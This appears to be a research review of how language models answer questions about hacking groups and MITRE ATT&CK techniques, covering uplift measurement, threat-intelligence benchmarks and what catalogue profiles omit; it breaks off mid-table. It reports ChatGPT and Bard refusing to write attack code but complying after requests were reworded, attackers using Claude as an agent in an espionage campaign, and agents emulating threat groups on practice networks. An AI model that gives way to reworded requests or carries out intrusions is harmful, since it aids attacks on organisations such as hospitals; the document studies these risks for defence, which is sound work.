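# Misuse risk from language model answers about threat groups and attack techniques

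## Threat groups, the ATT&amp;CK catalogue and the meaning of uplift

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about computer intrusions. For example, they can name the hacking groups that have attacked hospitals, describe how those groups usually work, and sort an intruder's actions into the categories that security staff use. Defenders want such answers for cyber threat intelligence (collecting and analysing information about attackers to guide defence) and for rehearsing their response to an attack. Attackers can ask the same questions, and how much they gain depends heavily on what was already public, because the answers rest mostly on published reports of past intrusions. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, uses those reports to compile ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attacker behaviour.

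### How groups get their names

A threat group is a named set of intrusions that analysts attribute to one actor. Analysts name the group when they find the same malware, servers and habits across several victims and conclude that one actor is responsible. They link the name to particular people only later, if ever.

Security companies group and name attackers separately, each based on the activity it can see and each with its own naming scheme. Microsoft uses weather terms, with the second word of a name giving the country or motive. Russian state groups are Blizzard, Chinese ones are Typhoon, and criminals who want money are Tempest. An adjective distinguishes groups within a family. A newly found cluster is called Storm, followed by a four-digit number, until analysts know enough to name it or merge it into a group they already track. CrowdStrike uses animals, with bears for Russia and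 pandas for China.

For example, Zettl-Schabath, Bund and colleagues list one Russian group as APT29 at Mandiant, Cozy Bear at CrowdStrike, Nobelium at Microsoft (which now calls it Midnight Blizzard), CozyDuke at F-Secure, Cloaked Ursa at Palo Alto and Fritillary at Symantec. MITRE lists it as APT29 and gives 14 associated names, which do not include Cloaked Ursa or Fritillary.

The names are also not strict synonyms. MITRE warns that groups defined by different organisations may overlap only partly, and it does not present associated names as exact matches. Some analysts treat APT19 and Deep Panda as the same Chinese group, but it is unclear from public information whether they are right. Naming is even less consistent for North Korea. Some researchers report all of the state's hacking under the name Lazarus Group, while others divide it into several groups, such as Andariel and APT38.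 A question about "Lazarus" can therefore have two correct answers, one much broader than the other.

In June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it and Microsoft would map their threat group names to each other. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, they had soon matched more than 80, but they did not agree on common names. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* objects that defenders still lack a public naming system that no vendor owns, and quotes the companies' view that a universal standard "is not practical and may not be possible".

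### The parts of the catalogue

ATT&CK began in 2013 as part of a MITRE research project. One team imitated known attackers on a live part of MITRE's network while another tried to detect them, and the two teams needed a common vocabulary. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". Sub-techniques are narrower versions of a technique, and a procedure is the specific way an attacker carried out a technique. MITRE's page on the Russian group, *APT29* (2017, revised July 2026), has examples of nearly every part of this scheme.

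| Part | What it records | Example from APT29 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's aim at one stage | Credential Access: getting hold of passwords and the like |
| Technique | A general way of achieving the aim | Brute Force: guessing passwords |
| Sub-technique | A narrower form of the technique | Password Spraying: trying a few common passwords on many accounts |
| Procedure | One attacker's specific implementation | A cited statement that APT29 has conducted password spraying |
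| Group | The named cluster of activity | APT29, active since at least 2008 |
| Campaign | A set of intrusions within a limited period | SolarWinds Compromise, August 2019 to January 2021 |
| Software | Malware, or tools that also have honest uses | Sunburst (malware), Mimikatz (tool) |

The page opens with a short description that attributes the group to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service and lists its usual targets as government networks in Europe and NATO countries, research institutes and think tanks. Two campaigns follow, each with its own dates and techniques. In the SolarWinds campaign, the intruders tampered with a supplier's software to reach the supplier's customers. Most of the page is a table of techniques, with procedure notes that vary widely in detail. The note on password spraying is one short sentence, while others name the program or built-in Windows command the group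 used.

Each note started as a passage in somebody's report. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe in *MITRE ATT&CK* how that passage reaches the catalogue. An analyst first checks whether the source has been reliable before, whether other analysts respect it, whether it states its evidence and confidence, and whether anyone corroborates it. Spelling mistakes count against it. The usual sources are company blogs, but the analyst can use a social media post if they find it reliable. MITRE does not base its intelligence on groups on leaked or classified documents, so a group page should contain nothing that was secret until MITRE published it.

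The analyst then matches the reported behaviour to the most specific entry that the wording supports. If the report describes password spraying, the note goes under that sub-technique. If it mentions a brute-force attack without saying which kind, the note goes under the parent technique, Brute Force. The analyst never files the same procedure under both, though one action may also fit several different techniques. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to guess at missing details. For example, if a report says that malware communicated over ordinary web traffic but doesn't name the network port, the analyst should not assume the usual one. The group's page lists what the intruders did by hand and links to a page for each piece of software they used, which lists what the malware does automatically. Every entry cites the original report so that readers can check it.

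This method has two limits. First, victims and investigators never publish most of the incidents they discover, so each group's list covers only part of what the group does, as MITRE says. (The entries also leave out much that an attacker would need.) Second, many groups share the same techniques, and Strom and colleagues advise against using techniques alone to attribute an intrusion to a group. A model that names a group from a list of techniques goes against this advice.

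### How large the catalogue is

Published counts of ATT&CK techniques and groups differ partly because MITRE keeps retired entries in its data files. *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) counts version 18.1 with and without those entries. Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud services, has 835 techniques and sub-techniques in the raw files and 691 when retired entries are excluded. The number of groups falls from 187 to 172.

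MITRE's *Version History* shows that version 19 replaced version 18.1 in April 2026 and that version 20 followed on October 13. MITRE has since released version 20.1 to correct small errors.

| Enterprise version | Published | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Groups | Campaigns | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.1 | October 2025 | 14 | 691 | 172 | 52 | 784 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 15 | 697 | 174 | 56 | 821 |
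| 20 | October 2026 | 15 | 706 | 178 | 57 | 842 |

The totals have grown slowly, but MITRE also reorganizes the existing catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for the April release reports that the tactic Defense Evasion was split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A model that learned the catalogue before the split will give a tactic that no longer exists, and a test written before the split will mark that answer as correct. The October release notes, also titled *Updates* (2026), announce a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and new techniques that involve AI.

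### Five levels of output

"Helping with a cyberattack" can mean anything from providing a sentence of recent history to carrying out a break-in, and we can learn little about one end of that range from evidence about the other. We can usefully divide a model's output into five levels by how much of the attacker's work it does. These levels are a working scheme, and ATT&CK has no such scale.

The security staff at Alder Vale, a fictional hospital, are worried about ransomware, which is malware that locks an organisation's files until it pays. They are thinking of a real group, which MITRE's *Wizard Spider* (2020) describes as a Russia-based criminal group, also known as FIN12, that has run ransomware campaigns against targets including hospitals. The staff might send a model these requests.

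| Level | Sample request |
|---|---|
| 1. Naming a group | "Which ransomware groups have attacked hospitals like Alder Vale?" |
| 2. Mapping behaviour to techniques | "A clerk at Alder Vale opened an infected attachment, and later a stranger logged in with her password. Which ATT&CK techniques are these?" |
| 3. Writing an exercise scenario | "Write a two-hour discussion exercise in which Alder Vale's managers lose access to patient records on a Friday night." |
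| 4. Supplying a working procedure | "Write a script that renames the dummy files on Alder Vale's isolated test machine, so that we can see whether the ransomware alarm goes off." |
| 5. Carrying out the attack through an agent | "Run that test on the isolated machine yourself, check which alarms went off, adjust it and write up the results." |

A good answer to the first request would include Wizard Spider. A good answer to the second would be Spearphishing Attachment and Valid Accounts, both of which appear on that group's page. Unlike these answers and the exercise scenario, which are text to read, the script is code to run. It also differs from a "procedure" in ATT&CK's sense, which records what an attacker once did somewhere else, because the script has to work now on the system in question.

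With an agent (a model connected to tools, which takes actions over many steps), the person no longer has to run anything or work out what to do when a step fails. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the clearest reason for treating agents as a separate level. Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined an espionage campaign that the company had reported in November 2025. The attackers used Claude to execute commands and decide on next steps, whereas a less ambitious user would have asked it for advice. The campaign involved 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of accounts that the team rated medium-risk, so counting techniques did not reveal what was unusual about it. Version 18 of ATT&CK also had no identifier for an AI that links the stages of an attack together by itself.

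The level describes the output, not the wording of the request. A model asked for an exercise scenario might add working commands, and part of its answer would then be a working procedure.

All five of Alder Vale's requests are dual-use, meaning that a defender or an attacker could plausibly make them. A criminal who wanted ransomware tested against a common alarm could send the fourth one word for word, and the model cannot verify whether the machine is isolated or who owns it. Security work had this problem long before language models. ATT&CK defines a "tool" as software that a defender, a hired tester or an adversary could use, and Strom and colleagues suggest that hired testers consult the catalogue to plan operations around a network's defences. The levels differ in how much damage could follow if the person asking has lied. A lie told to support the first request yields a name that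 anyone can look up, whereas the same lie told to an agent could lead to an intrusion.

### What uplift means

Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

The two rates have to come from people of similar skill who attempt the same task in the same time. These conditions don't specify what the people without the model may use instead, and the result can depend on that.

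Suppose that 400 volunteers, in four groups of 100, each try to break into a copy of Alder Vale's network within a week. (The numbers are invented.) One group has the model under study, and 30 of its members succeed. Of the other three groups, one has no help, one has a search engine, and one has an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) with its refusals removed.

| Comparison group has | Successes out of 100 | Uplift in percentage points | 95% interval |
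|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 25 | 15 to 35 |
| A search engine | 18 | 12 | 0 to 24 |
| An unrestricted open-weight model | 28 | 2 | −11 to 15 |

The last column gives the range of true values that fit such a result reasonably well, allowing for chance in who was assigned to each group. Even with 100 people in each group, an uplift of 2 points can't be distinguished from no uplift, or from a model that makes people perform slightly worse.

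Hardly any real attacker works with no help, so the figure of 25 has little practical use. The search engine is the right comparison for asking what a language model adds to the internet as it was before. For naming a group, it is hard for a model to improve on a search engine, which leads straight to MITRE's free page. A company deciding whether its own model should refuse has more reason to use the open-weight figure, because if the people it turns away download the other model, refusing prevents 2 successes in 100 rather than 25. But if every developer uses this comparison, each can point to the others' models and report an uplift near zero, even though together they have raised the success rate from 18 to about 30 in 100. The open-weight figure also goes out of date whenever a better open-weight model appears.

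People also use "uplift" more loosely. Guru and colleagues write of the uplift that accounts got from Claude, and they rank the accounts by a score that adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The score identifies which accounts deserve attention first, but they state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Because it involves no comparison group, it also can't show what those people would have managed without Claude.

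A model might also change things other than the success rate. A skilled crew that would have got in anyway may take two days instead of ten. That is uplift in speed, and the subtraction above gives zero for this. Speed matters because defenders have less time to notice the attack and the crew can start on the next target sooner. Uplift in scale means more attempts by the same attackers. The number of attackers can also rise if people who previously lacked the skill start trying.

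The effects of more attackers, more attempts and a higher success rate multiply. Suppose 20 attackers each make 4 attempts a month and 5% of attempts succeed, giving 4 successful intrusions a month. Doubling the success rate would give 8, tripling the attempts per attacker would give 12, and increasing the number of attackers to 50 would give 10. All three changes together would give 50 × 12 × 0.10, or 60 intrusions a month. That is fifteen times the original number, although the success rate has risen by only 5 percentage points.

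Newcomers complicate the measurement further because they are likely to be less skilled than existing attackers. If the extra 30 attackers each make 4 attempts a month and succeed 2% of the time, they lower the average success rate from 5% to 3.2% but still add more than two intrusions a month. A trial that assigns every participant a target and counts successes would miss this increase, because the researchers choose in advance who attempts an attack.

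## How accurately models name groups and map techniques

Researchers have tested the two lowest levels of output, naming groups and mapping behaviour to techniques, with questions whose answers they already knew. The tests cover three skills that are easy to confuse. Recall means answering questions about catalogue facts, such as which malware a group has used. Technique mapping means matching a description in ordinary words to ATT&CK identifiers. Attribution means identifying a group from a description that doesn't name it. Models have scored high on recall, lower on mapping and lowest on attribution, so a model that knows the facts in APT29's catalogue entry may still be poor at identifying the group from a description of its activity.

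### From a report to technique identifiers

Suppose that Alder Vale's security staff paste a report about a ransomware attack into a chatbot and ask which techniques it describes. The model has to find each passage that describes an attacker's action and name the technique that fits. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adversary who "harvested credentials from memory", which ATT&CK lists as T1003.001, LSASS Memory. (LSASS is the Windows process that handles logins.) A model that can't look anything up relies on what it learned in training. Its training data almost certainly included ATT&CK's pages and reports that print identifiers next to descriptions, so it has learned which wordings and identifiers tend to go together. It generates the identifier a few characters at a time, like any other text, and nothing checks that the identifier exists or belongs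 to the name beside it.

Retrieval gives the model catalogue entries to read. A program first converts every entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the passage from the report in the same way and ranks the entries by their similarity to the passage, usually measured as the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as vectors. The top few entries, often five, go into the prompt with the passage, and the model chooses among them.

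Searching MITRE's catalogue for the technique a passage describes often fails because report writers and MITRE use different words for the same action, and because one passage may describe several actions. When Cheng and colleagues searched with whole passages, the correct entry ranked 6.5th on average, just too low to be included in the model's prompt. They got better results by having the model split the passage into single actions, reword each in the catalogue's vocabulary and search for each one. In their example, a sentence about criminals encrypting files with the extension ".cuba" becomes "file encryption", "business disruption" and "ransom extortion". A search with those phrases finds T1486, Data Encrypted for Impact.

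### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose now that the report on Alder Vale's desk contains eight techniques and the model returns six, of which four are correct.

| Technique | In the report | In the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Yes | Yes |
| Valid Accounts | Yes | Yes |
| OS Credential Dumping | Yes | Yes |
| Data Encrypted for Impact | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain Capabilities | Yes | No |
| Remote Services | Yes | No |
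| Exfiltration Over Web Service | Yes | No |
| Inhibit System Recovery | Yes | No |
| Develop Capabilities | No | Yes |
| Brute Force | No | Yes |

The attackers in this report bought their malware, which maps to Obtain Capabilities. The model instead answered Develop Capabilities, which covers attackers who make their own. Brute Force appears in the report only as a technique the group once used against another victim.

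Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the report's techniques that the model found. F1 combines them:

precision = 4 / 6 = 67%

recall = 4 / 8 = 50%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. A model that returned 40 techniques, including all eight correct ones, would have 100% recall and 20% precision. The ordinary average would be 60%, but F1 would be 33%. In the example, the mistake about the malware counts twice, as a wrong answer and as a missed technique.

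Cheng and colleagues used this measure to compare the ways of mapping a passage. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 83% without retrieval, 74% with plain retrieval and 90% when it first split the passage into single actions. Plain retrieval lowered its score because GPT-5 had already learned much of the catalogue in training, and each wrong entry in the prompt can become a wrong answer. Plain retrieval raised the score of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model that had learned little of the catalogue, from 13% to 28%. Splitting the passage raised it no further.

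Retrieval also helped all seven open-weight models in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), which maps low-level records of a Linux computer's activity to attack techniques. It helped by up to 15 percentage points, but the best of these setups still trailed a leading cloud model by 24 points. That gap matters to an organisation like Alder Vale if it doesn't want to send its logs to an outside company.

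### From a description to a group

Attribution from memory starts with the same reading, but the model has to combine the clues instead of labelling each one. It picks the group that best matches the victims, malware, servers and techniques together. With web search, it can look up a distinctive clue and read a security company's report that names the group.

The name of a rare piece of malware can identify a threat group, which shared techniques rarely do. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample attribution question that omits the group's name but mentions malware called Voldemort and ToughProgress, and the expected answer is APT41. A model that has learned who uses ToughProgress can answer correctly without considering the attackers' behaviour. Alder Vale's staff would instead start from logs, possibly involving malware that nobody has named yet.

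The expected answer in such a test is also a security company's published judgement, so a model gets no credit for a different answer, even if the company was wrong.

### Three benchmarks and their scores

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) tested models on five tasks. For the recall task, GPT-4o drafted multiple-choice questions, mostly from MITRE's pages, and people checked them and kept 2,500. For mapping, models had to list the techniques in each of 60 malware descriptions. For attribution, they had to name the group behind each of 50 company reports in which placeholders replaced the names of groups and campaigns. In the other two tasks, they had to identify the type of weakness underlying a software vulnerability and predict the vulnerability's severity. GPT-4, the strongest model overall, answered 71% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, had an F1 of 64% on mapping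 and named the right group for 52% of the reports.

AthenaBench, a larger successor from the same team, draws on live sources so that the team can keep it up to date. It has 3,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 mapping questions and 100 attribution questions. Each mapping question describes a scenario in a few sentences and has one correct technique. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios from the catalogue's descriptions of the techniques while avoiding their phrasing. AthenaBench keeps the two vulnerability tasks and adds one on choosing defences against a described attack.

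| Model | Catalogue facts and general knowledge | Technique mapping | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 36% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 52% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 76% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 76% | 39% |

Mapping scores more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Attribution scores rose by 8 points, which could easily be chance on 100 questions. Web search raised GPT-5's attribution score much more, from 39% to 63%, but raised its mapping score only from 76% to 80%. The questions all come from published reports, so a search can usually find something relevant. Search should help less with an intrusion that nobody has written about.

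GPT-5 had some advantages in this test. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that it wrote much of the material. GPT-5 and a Gemini Pro model also screened the multiple-choice questions, and human reviewers looked only at those that at least one of the two models got wrong. The reviewers deleted 279 questions as ambiguous or lacking context.

CTIConnect, which Cheng and colleagues first released in 2025 as CTIArena, has 1,860 questions in nine tasks. In two tasks, the model reads a passage from a report and identifies either ATT&CK techniques or types of software weakness. In four, it links an entry in one public catalogue to the matching entry in another. In the other three, it combines several reports into a profile of a group, the history of a malware family or the timeline of a campaign. None of the tasks involves identifying who was behind an unattributed intrusion.

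The linking tasks show how much the multiple-choice format helps with catalogue facts. In one, the model reads an entry from CAPEC, MITRE's separate catalogue of attack patterns, and must name the corresponding ATT&CK technique without answer options. GPT-5's F1 was 9% from memory and 99% with the best retrieval method. A model may therefore recognise the right answer among five options but be unable to produce an exact cross-reference unaided.

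The scores also depend on how each benchmark is run. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight security benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One benchmark ended every answer at the first line break, which cut off one model before it answered, and fixing this raised that model's score by 86 points. CTIBench and AthenaBench share two pairs of very similar tasks, yet the model rankings within each pair barely agreed, mainly because the benchmarks differed in whether they gave partial credit and how they treated aliases. An automated check of 998 questions where most models disagreed with the official answer found that answer wrong in 238. A difference of a few points between two models on these tests is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

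### Newer models on logs and whole reports

Two studies from autumn 2026 used newer models and harder material. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, ran malware samples in a sandbox (an isolated machine that records what a program does) and gave models the resulting logs. Two analysts had labelled each log independently and then resolved their disagreements. The 45 logs in the final test contained 254 labelled techniques. For comparison, the team ran Sigma, a public library of fixed detection rules, on the same logs. The precision and recall below are calculated from the study's counts.

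| Method | Techniques returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 388 | 227 | 59% | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 303 | 201 | 66% | 79% | 72% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 260 | 186 | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| Sigma rules | 197 | 37 | 19% | 15% | 16% |

The three models have almost the same F1 but would leave an analyst with quite different work. Claude Opus 4.8 missed only 27 techniques but named 161 wrong ones, which the analyst would have to remove. GLM 5.2 named 74 wrong techniques and missed 68 correct ones. When a model named the right technique, it usually named the right sub-technique too.

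The models mostly struggled to judge the evidence. For ten techniques, every model missed the technique in some logs that showed it and reported it in some logs that didn't. The models evidently knew these techniques but couldn't reliably tell whether a particular log showed them. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark modelled on analysts' daily work, also lists technique mapping among the tasks where models still fall short of experts.

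*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested how well DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol could extract the group responsible, the vulnerabilities and the techniques from full-length reports about real campaigns. Extraction is easier than attribution because the report usually names the group. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 96% of the groups on the reference list, but only 34% of the group names it returned were on that list. For techniques, its recall was 81% and its precision was 30%. GPT-6.1 Sol was no better than DeepSeek's cheap model at extracting groups, and chance could explain the difference between their results.

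These precision figures understate the models' accuracy because the reference list contains only the main entities in each campaign. Qian had two other language models judge a sample of 360 answers and weighted the results to represent the whole set. About 66% were background mentions, such as a group the report named for comparison. Another 20% were relevant to the incident but missing from the reference list, and only 1.2% had no basis in the text.

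### Typical errors

Invented answers therefore seem to be rare when the model is given a report. Outdated answers are harder to avoid when the model works from memory, because MITRE keeps revising the catalogue. A short script can catch both by rejecting any identifier that is not in the current version. Vasan and colleagues point out that a language model can also read the current catalogue in its prompt, whereas older mapping software needs retraining whenever the catalogue changes.

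A script can't catch a valid identifier attached to the wrong behaviour. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) tested 29 mapping methods on 90 reports about three well-known campaigns. The language-model methods all used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In the SolarWinds reports, 5 of the best method's 15 wrong techniques had descriptions very similar to that of a correct one, as with Develop Capabilities and Obtain Capabilities.

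Aliases cause mistakes by both models and the people who score them. For one question in CTIBench, the expected answer was Chrysene and GPT-4 answered OilRig. Alam and colleagues, who checked every answer by hand, accepted this as another name for the same group. For a report on MuddyWater, GPT-4 answered APT35, a different group that also operates from Iran. Alam and colleagues called this answer "plausible", and counting all such answers raises GPT-4's score from 52% to 86%. An answer like this may be good enough for someone who only wants to know the likely country, but not for someone who wants to search a network for MuddyWater's malware.

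Asking a model how sure it is doesn't help much in telling which answers are correct. In Qian's tests, the models' average stated confidence was above 80%, while at most 32% of their answers matched the reference list. Asking the same question five times and counting how often each answer recurred was a better guide. Among the 30% of group names that DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated most consistently, half were correct, compared with 32% overall.

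However, repetition does not protect against a false statement in the source. Qian took 45 answers that the models had given with high confidence and added to the report one sentence that wrongly attributed the activity. The models changed at least 95.6% of these answers to match the false attribution. Alam and colleagues warned in 2024 that people could use language models to write convincing but false threat reports. A defender's model that reads such a report may well repeat its claims.

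A model may also have seen the test reports during training and be able to remember the answers. In CTIBench, GPT-4 named the right group for 58% of the reports published before its training data ended and 42% of the later ones. With only 50 reports in total, chance could explain a gap of this size, and two of the five models did better on the later reports. GPT-4's score for mapping techniques hardly changed, from 65% to 62%. The models in the Linux study may also have seen its attack scenarios during training, because they came from a public library. The study recommends using newly written scenarios in future tests.

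### What a wrong answer costs each side

F1 weights all mistakes equally, but some matter more to a defender than others. In the worked example, it would hardly matter to Alder Vale that the model confused buying malware with developing it, since neither happens on the hospital's network. Missing Inhibit System Recovery, which covers deleting or disabling backups, would matter a great deal, because staff who rely on the model's list may not check whether an intruder could reach the hospital's backups.

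Haque and colleagues measured this kind of loss by linking each technique to the security controls that protect against it. The techniques in the SolarWinds reports called for 35 controls, and the methods with the best coverage missed 8 of them. Wrongly reported techniques can also lead an organisation to spend money on controls that the campaign gave it no reason to buy. A wrong attribution can send investigators looking for another group's tools. GPT-4 once attributed an APT41 report to APT29, which would have pointed investigators to Russia instead of China.

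An attacker usually doesn't need to know a technique's ATT&CK name. Someone with a stolen password can log in without knowing that this is listed in ATT&CK as Valid Accounts. Mapping means naming an action that has already happened, whereas an attacker needs to find an action that will achieve an aim. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can help with that, so neither GPT-5's 92% on catalogue questions nor its 39% on attribution is evidence of whether it is dangerous or safe.

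Accuracy would matter to an attacker in a few cases. Vasan and colleagues warn that adversaries could misuse automated threat intelligence to evade detection, for instance by mapping their own actions to see which ones defenders are likely to notice. An attacker imitating a particular group also needs a correct description of it. But attackers can often try a step to see whether it works, while a defender may not learn that the model missed a technique until an attacker uses it.

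## What a group profile leaves an attacker to do

Suppose a criminal who wants to attack Alder Vale asks a chatbot about Wizard Spider and gets a perfect answer, with every alias, piece of malware and technique on MITRE's page. The answer describes what somebody else did to other victims and contains nothing about Alder Vale. To get into the hospital, the criminal still needs an employee who will open the attachment, a password that works, or an unfixed flaw in a program the hospital runs. Once inside, they have to find the patient records and the backups before anyone notices.

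### The argument from public information

The argument for letting models answer such questions freely is that a criminal can learn the same things in a few minutes from MITRE's page, which is free and easy to find. The uplift is therefore about zero. Even if the page were secret, it wouldn't help much, because it leaves out most of what an attack needs. On this view, refusing to discuss Wizard Spider protects nobody and hinders hospital staff who ask about the group.

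This reasoning works well for simple factual questions, such as which groups have attacked hospitals. But it depends on public facts being equally useful to everyone, however they get them. A model could make public facts more useful by gathering them from many reports, explaining them to someone who wouldn't have understood them, fitting them to a particular target, or passing them to an agent that acts on them.

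MITRE has already gathered much of this information, so a model saves the most time on reports that MITRE hasn't processed yet. The time saved is probably small compared with the rest of the attacker's work. In an invented example, a crew spends 80 hours on an intrusion, including two hours reading about other groups. A model that cuts the reading to ten minutes shortens the whole job by about 2%. An analyst who spends most of the job reading such reports would save far more.

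Explanations help newcomers most. A catalogue entry on credential dumping is written for readers who already know how Windows stores passwords, whereas a model will explain this and answer follow-up questions. Any uplift would appear mainly as more people attempting attacks. However, textbooks and free courses explain the same things, and students and new hospital staff need the same explanations. It is different when a user goes on to ask for commands that work, because the answer is then a working procedure, the fourth of the five levels of output.

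Fitting facts to a target and passing them to an agent are more serious, because they provide what the criminal outside Alder Vale lacks.

### What MITRE's data omits

Security testers who re-enact known attacks on their own machines have a similar problem, which a group at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology has measured in two studies. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX* (Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues, 2025) examined what the catalogue leaves out about carrying out an attack. (STIX is the machine-readable format of MITRE's data files.) AutoSUT (Barbieri and colleagues) examined what the catalogue leaves out about the target, or "system under test", which needs the right operating system, programs and vulnerabilities before testers can re-enact the attack.

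| What a tester needs | What MITRE's data files hold |
|---|---|
| The aim of each technique and the platforms it works on | Given for all 691 techniques |
| The privileges and system requirements of each technique | Given for none |
| The order of the steps in a campaign | No field for it |
| The version of each piece of malware and each tool | Some indication for 2.4% of 784 entries, none for the other 97.6% |
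| The specific vulnerability used in a campaign | Named for 5 of 52 campaigns (9.6%) |

The last figure includes vulnerabilities that appear only in the free text of the data files, and would be 2 campaigns without them. Some of the other campaigns may not have needed a vulnerability, since phishing and stolen passwords also count as ways in.

Ferraz and colleagues checked whether the campaigns follow a common pattern that could substitute for the missing order. They arranged each campaign's techniques in ATT&CK's usual tactic order and searched pairs of campaigns for shared sequences. These sequences were short, and randomised campaigns shared similar ones. The most common combination of five techniques, in any order, appeared in only 6 of 51 campaigns. The catalogue therefore doesn't contain a standard procedure that a reader or a model could extract.

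One example from Ferraz and colleagues is ShadowRay, a campaign against exposed servers running Ray, a program that spreads computing work over many machines. The structured entry records that the intruders exploited a public-facing application. It doesn't specify which part of the program to contact, what to send it, or how to tell whether the attempt worked. The researchers had to supply these details themselves. In a second example, an intrusion that spread over several machines, the number of assumptions they had to make grew quickly with each new machine.

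Both studies measured how well testers could reconstruct past attacks, so any conclusion about attackers is an inference. The 97.6% figure is especially easy to misread. ATT&CK's software entries describe the malware and tools that intruders used, so the missing versions are mostly of those programs, not the ones their victims ran. A criminal targeting Alder Vale needs facts about its network today, which no catalogue of past attacks could contain. They hardly need to know which version of a tool another group used years ago, and they don't need to rebuild an old victim's network.

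Some of the missing details also matter less to an attacker than to a tester who wants to copy the group's attack faithfully. Barbieri and colleagues replaced the remote-login program on their test machines, and later the web server program, and the same series of attack steps still worked each time. They also acknowledge that MITRE's structured fields contain less information than the reports behind them. The two studies therefore support the claim that a group profile is far from a usable plan, but they don't show that the missing details are hard to fill in.

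### From descriptions to working code

Within months of ChatGPT's release, researchers tried using language models to write the code that a group profile leaves out. Charan, Chunduri and colleagues (2023), in *From Text to MITRE Techniques*, asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for code to carry out the ten techniques most common in malware from 2022. Both models refused at first and complied after the researchers reworded their requests. The code initially produced errors, so the researchers pasted the messages back and asked for corrections. ChatGPT usually fixed the problem, but Bard often returned the same faulty code.

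Charan and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT gives amateur attackers new capabilities, but no amateurs took part in their study. Security researchers judged and corrected the code, and there was no comparison group working from a search engine. Administrators also routinely use some of the ten techniques, such as looking up a computer's settings or scheduling a task. The study is now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration that a model could turn a catalogue entry into code.

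Ferraz and colleagues later measured this step. Without human help, procedures written by a language model worked for 38 of 101 techniques (37.6%) from eight campaigns. Most of the failures came from small mistakes in settings, and many more procedures worked after someone corrected them by hand. The conditions were favourable because the team had built the target machines with the vulnerabilities the techniques required. A criminal outside Alder Vale would first have to find such a vulnerability.

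Small mistakes matter a great deal when one step depends on another. ShadowRay's entry lists ten techniques. If each worked 37.6% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected anything, all ten would work about once in 18,000 attempts:

0.376^10 ≈ 0.00006

If corrections raised the rate to 95% per step (an invented figure), all ten steps would work 60% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can often skip or work around one. Even so, the difference suggests that correcting errors may matter more than writing a good first draft. Specialists can correct errors that many novices can't, so the same code may help a novice much less. An agent could narrow the gap between them, because it receives the error message directly and can try again without the user understanding it.

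Some working code is also public. Ferraz and colleagues suggest reusing Atomic Red Team, a free library of small tests that carry out individual ATT&CK techniques so that defenders can check their alarms. The public-information argument therefore also applies to part of the fourth level. Where a public test exists, the model mainly helps by adapting it to a particular machine.

### Five group profiles on two networks

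In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave group profiles directly to agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with the usual tools of a hired security tester and instructions to behave like one of five groups: the Russian groups APT28, APT29 and APT44 (also called Sandworm), the Chinese group APT41, or the North Korean Lazarus Group. The team built each profile from MITRE's page on the group. A profile described the group's identity, habits and preferred techniques in about 3,000 to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It also included example commands, which gave the agents more practical help than a list of techniques would.

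The agents attacked two practice networks supplied by CYBER RANGES. The enterprise network imitates a technology company and has about 20 machines. The military network, built for an intelligence exercise, imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency and has about 15 machines, with firewalls separating its parts. Another agent defended the network in every run, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

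The team ran every combination of five profiles, two networks and two defenders once, 20 runs in total. The table shows the number of machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Network | Defender | APT28 | APT29 | APT41 | APT44 | Lazarus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
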